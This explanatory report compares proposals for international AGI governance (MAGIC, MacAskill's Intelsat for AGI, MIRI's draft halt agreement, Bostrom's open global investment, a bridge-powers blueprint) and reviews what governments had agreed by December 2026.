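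The critic recommends competent regulators whose work outsiders can verify, rather than independent ones. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside agencies within Party-led ministries. Foreign supervisors could monitor local officials under the more diplomatic label of technical assistance. To keep China's government committed, the treaty would combine sanctions with rewards such as advanced chips with built-in safeguards, senior roles in GUARD and exclusive use of tested models. All parties would also commit early to sharing the gains if any of them developed a safe and highly profitable AGI.

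In the clean-air case, local obstruction gave way once the central government decided to act, which suggests that it is easier to manage than a loss of central government support. Better inspectors would not save the treaty if either the Chinese or the US government stopped wanting it. The critic acknowledges that the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the larger obstacle.

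### The Montreal Protocol

Trade penalties and payments have worked together before. Hausenloy and colleagues briefly cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every state eventually ratified it. The Protocol barred members from trading CFCs with non-members and from importing non-members' products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers, and it lost more of them as other countries joined.

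China and India still stayed out at first. Hundreds of millions of their people did not yet own refrigerators, and both governments objected to paying for damage that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of the switch in developing countries, which already had ten more years to comply. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In terms of the joining model, the trade penalty alone was not enough, and a modest payment helped persuade them to join.

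The fund also did much to solve the commitment problem. It paid to convert factories during the phase-out, and the amended treaty recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. If rich countries had stopped paying, developing countries would have had grounds to slow down. MAGIC's members could copy this by linking each reduction in the cap to a payment.

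The comparison fails because a state that gives up AGI may be giving up a decisive military and economic advantage, for which there is no substitute. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs that kept food just as cold, and no country could have dominated the others by making the most CFCs. The extra cost of converting a factory was also fairly easy to calculate, whereas governments could argue endlessly about their chances of winning an AGI race.

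Cheating on the CFC ban was also easier to detect, because anyone with the right instruments can measure a gas in the air from a neighbouring country. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei, and emissions fell after the discovery. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because it draws a lot of power and gives off heat, but the 37 chips that could break a three-year-old cap would fit in an ordinary server room.

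## How later proposals treat states outside the coalition

A state outside the MAGIC treaty remains invited to join, but it gets no share of the benefits and no AI chips from members. Four designs published since mid-2025 set different terms. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" that would pay outsiders that refrain from racing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drops the joint laboratory and would deny outsiders AI chips. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would let outsiders buy shares in the companies that build AGI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025)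 advises middle-sized states to pool resources to build their own frontier models.

| Design | Who is in | What outsiders get | What keeps outsiders from building their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that accepts the moratorium | An invitation to join | Denial of AI chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders including the US, plus later investors | Some profits, access and trade, if they stay below a compute limit | Loss of those benefits and of all AI-related trade |
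| Draft halt agreement | The US and China, then as many states as possible | Rented computing power under monitoring | Denial of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | The option to buy in | A financial stake in the leading company |
| Bridge-power partnership | Middle-sized states with AI talent and money | No fixed terms | Nothing |

### Intelsat for AGI

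MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply. Other countries could join by buying equity and accepting the rules. Very large companies could also invest, but they would have no votes. MacAskill would invite China to join later, since he presumes that the United States would refuse it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

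The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later investors could buy another 23% in stages. The remaining 10% would go to countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population.

A non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, and has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The draft treaty and its summary promise such a country:

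- a fraction of the project's profits, through the reserved equity;
- cheap but restricted access to models that the project chooses to open, and the ability to trade in AI-related and AI-generated products;
- a pledge that nobody will use the project's AI to infringe a country's sovereignty or for persecution at home;
- a fair share of any resources that become newly valuable.

A country not in good standing gets none of these benefits, and members exclude it from all AI-related trade. Only members get the further benefits of profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions, and the ability to buy frontier chips.

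MacAskill wants outsiders to gain from the project so that they have less reason to steal its models, spy on it or cut corners on safety to catch up. He also thinks this is fairer. Most countries would receive modest sums. If the project earned $1 trillion and the reserved pool covered 190 countries, each would get about $260 million from the half that is split equally, plus about $6 per inhabitant from the other half. India would get roughly $9 billion in total.

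China has about 17% of the world's people, so its share of the pool would be less than 1% of the profits. Under the joining model, that would not be enough to hold back a state with a serious chance of winning the race. For China to hold back, it would have to buy a much larger stake or fear losing trade more than it valued its own programme.

Compared with MAGIC, the plan can offer states that refuse to join a share of the benefits in return for restraint, and it states that share as a number. This weakens the incentive to join, although votes and chips would still attract many governments. The plan's compute limit is also a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so an outsider could comply while building systems that MAGIC would forbid to everyone but itself.

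A more basic objection is that the plan would make American dominance permanent. MacAskill himself writes that it lets the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controls, and he offers this as a reason for Washington to take part. With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including whether a non-member is in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any decision on a non-member's standing, and the nine founders, with 67% of the equity, could reach one without consulting anybody else.

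MacAskill concedes this under-represents most of the world's population. He thinks it may still be the best feasible arrangement, because the United States would not accept less influence. To restrain the United States, he would place half the data centres in other founding countries and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt its models and divide the parts among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He suspects the United States would reject the kill switches, and mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

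These safeguards protect the founders from one another but do little for outsiders. The draft treaty is also interim, and its members would negotiate a definitive one within five years of building AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Members could therefore revise the outsiders' 10% after AGI existed, when the founders would benefit least from the outsiders' restraint. MacAskill describes the note as closer to a work in progress than a finished proposal, and he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote it.

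### A halt without a joint laboratory

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 has no AGI project, because they think an international body would not know how to align AGI with human values any better than a company would. A globally monitored project appears only as one possible condition for lifting the agreement's restrictions, perhaps decades later.

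The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could later admit others. All other parties would follow its rules. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as MAGIC's, but would exempt no laboratory. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Parties would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities.

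The reward for joining is permission to own and use AI hardware. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, and sales to non-members would be denied by default. MIRI's proposal would add access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications, along with technical assistance and cost-sharing for poorer members. Members could keep using existing AI models and develop safe, specialised systems for purposes such as medicine. They could have these benefits immediately, whereas MAGIC's signatories would have to wait for a laboratory to succeed.

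Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues say the coalition could end this access too. Members might ban imports of AI services from non-parties, impose sanctions and refuse visas. They would also forbid their citizens from assisting prohibited research anywhere, because a few experienced researchers who moved abroad could greatly help a rival project.

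If these measures failed, or there were no time for them, any party could take "protective actions" against a state or company credibly working towards superintelligence, even a state that had never signed. Such actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying data centres. The draft rules out annexation and regime change, and requires the attacker to explain publicly what would make it stop. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards. Since the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

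The draft bases these powers on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article applies to armed attacks, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. A strike on a nuclear-armed state could also start the kind of catastrophe the agreement aims to prevent. The threat is therefore most credible against weaker states, which are also the least likely to build superintelligence.

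The draft avoids two of MAGIC's problems, since there is no AGI income to divide and no laboratory to trust. States that stay out would also face consequences well beyond losing chip imports. But the draft gives up the largest reward MAGIC could offer, and a country with few chips and no AI industry would gain little by signing. Leaving would also be hard, since MIRI's summary says a state must give 12 months' notice, during which the coalition may ensure that it cannot pursue superintelligence.

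### Shares in place of promises

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would leave AGI to one or more companies under government regulation and open their ownership to the world. He thinks the present situation already roughly fits this model, because anyone with access to the stock market can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. Governments would move closer to it by encouraging foreign ownership and promising not to nationalise the companies.

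In Bostrom's most detailed example, a single American company sells three classes of share. All pay the same profits, but a class A share carries one vote, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone in the world might buy class A, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Bostrom suggests a limit of perhaps 20% for any one foreign country.

The voting classes matter a great deal to outsiders because holders of class A shares could receive most of the profits but have little say in what the company built. If 90% of the shares were class A, 9% class B and 1% class C, class A holders would receive 90% of the profits and cast about 8% of the votes.

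Under Bostrom's proposal, foreign investors' claim to the benefits would rest on property. A shareholder knows what fraction it owns and can sell it before AGI arrives, whereas MAGIC's signatories would have to argue about what an "equitable" distribution means. Courts already enforce shareholders' claims, and many rich and powerful people would lose money if a government stopped respecting them. The protection is weaker between hostile states. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and a Chinese fund with a large stake in an American AGI company would face the same risk. Bostrom would spread data centres across several countries, partly so that other governments could seize them if the United States broke its commitments.

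The fairness objection is that people can buy only the shares they can afford. One percent of a company worth $1 trillion costs $10 billion, close to the annual output of Malawi. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity.

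By that comparison, open investment does better than an American national project, but not better than MAGIC. If every country signed and MAGIC divided its gains equally per person, the coefficient would be 0. Bostrom would answer that no such body is likely to exist in time. Open investment would also enrich the founders and early investors of AGI companies, some of whom critics blame for starting the race. Governments could tax those gains, but a tax heavy enough to remove them would destroy the security of property that the model depends on.

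Share ownership is a weak way to stop rival projects. Bostrom says it is "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals abandon their own efforts, only that it might reduce their urgency or scale. Dividends do not replace the military uses of AGI, and the host government could still refuse to export the best systems. Unlike a MAGIC signatory, a shareholder does not have to give anything up, so a government could own part of the leading company and still fund a competitor at home. The model can be set up faster because it requires no global treaty, but it does not make benefits conditional on restraint.

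### Middle-sized states on their own

The blueprint by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, addresses "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent and infrastructure but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. It puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other six G7 members 79,000 combined. These counts draw on Epoch AI's data on known clusters, so the proportions are more informative than the totals.

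Abecassis and colleagues argue that this leaves other states with a choice between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they do not, they fall behind economically and militarily. A joint project would give its members guaranteed, cheap access to frontier models. Members might share the licensing rights equally or in proportion to their contributions.

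The costs look manageable for a group of states. The blueprint projects that the cost of the largest training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Five planned European "gigafactories" would each have at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. Together they would hold nearly half the American chip count for 2025, although American companies are still building.

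The staffing plan seems more optimistic. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already left for American companies and might not want to return.

The blueprint acknowledges that the partnership would also depend on American chips. The United States could slow the partnership by refusing to export them, as MAGIC's signatories would have to do under the moratorium. The blueprint contains no comparable ban. It commits its project to responsible development in the hope that others will do the same to compete for researchers, but it would still add another developer to the race.

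A joint AGI project among middle-sized states would give its members more independence than MAGIC's promise of benefits, but they would lose the moratorium's protection. If the project were credible, it could also lead a coalition to offer them more for joining. A coalition can offer very little to a single middle-sized state, which has almost no chance of building AGI alone. MacAskill makes a similar point when he lists an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing, among the threats that might persuade the United States to accept partners. Countries that lack chips, money and researchers cannot make this threat.

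### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government had adopted any of these designs by early December 2026. The most prominent new agreement was the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The United States and China hold about 90% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement without them cannot impose a moratorium or deny chips to anyone.

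The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. The version published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) refers to making advanced AI "widely available to all", a phrase that gives no state a right to access or income. The declaration also states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is hard to reconcile with giving one laboratory a monopoly.

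Two weeks later, on 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such methods would help any of the treaties above, since each needs a way to tell whether a state is complying. He left membership, penalties and the division of benefits to the negotiators.

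The Barbados summit came closer to benefit sharing, as its participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. MAGIC would offer countries benefits in return for giving up advanced development, whereas the regional pools would help them develop their own AI. A basic allocation would not be enough to produce a frontier model, so the pools could coexist with MAGIC if they were subject to a compute cap, but Mottley's wider principle would be harder to reconcile with a moratorium.
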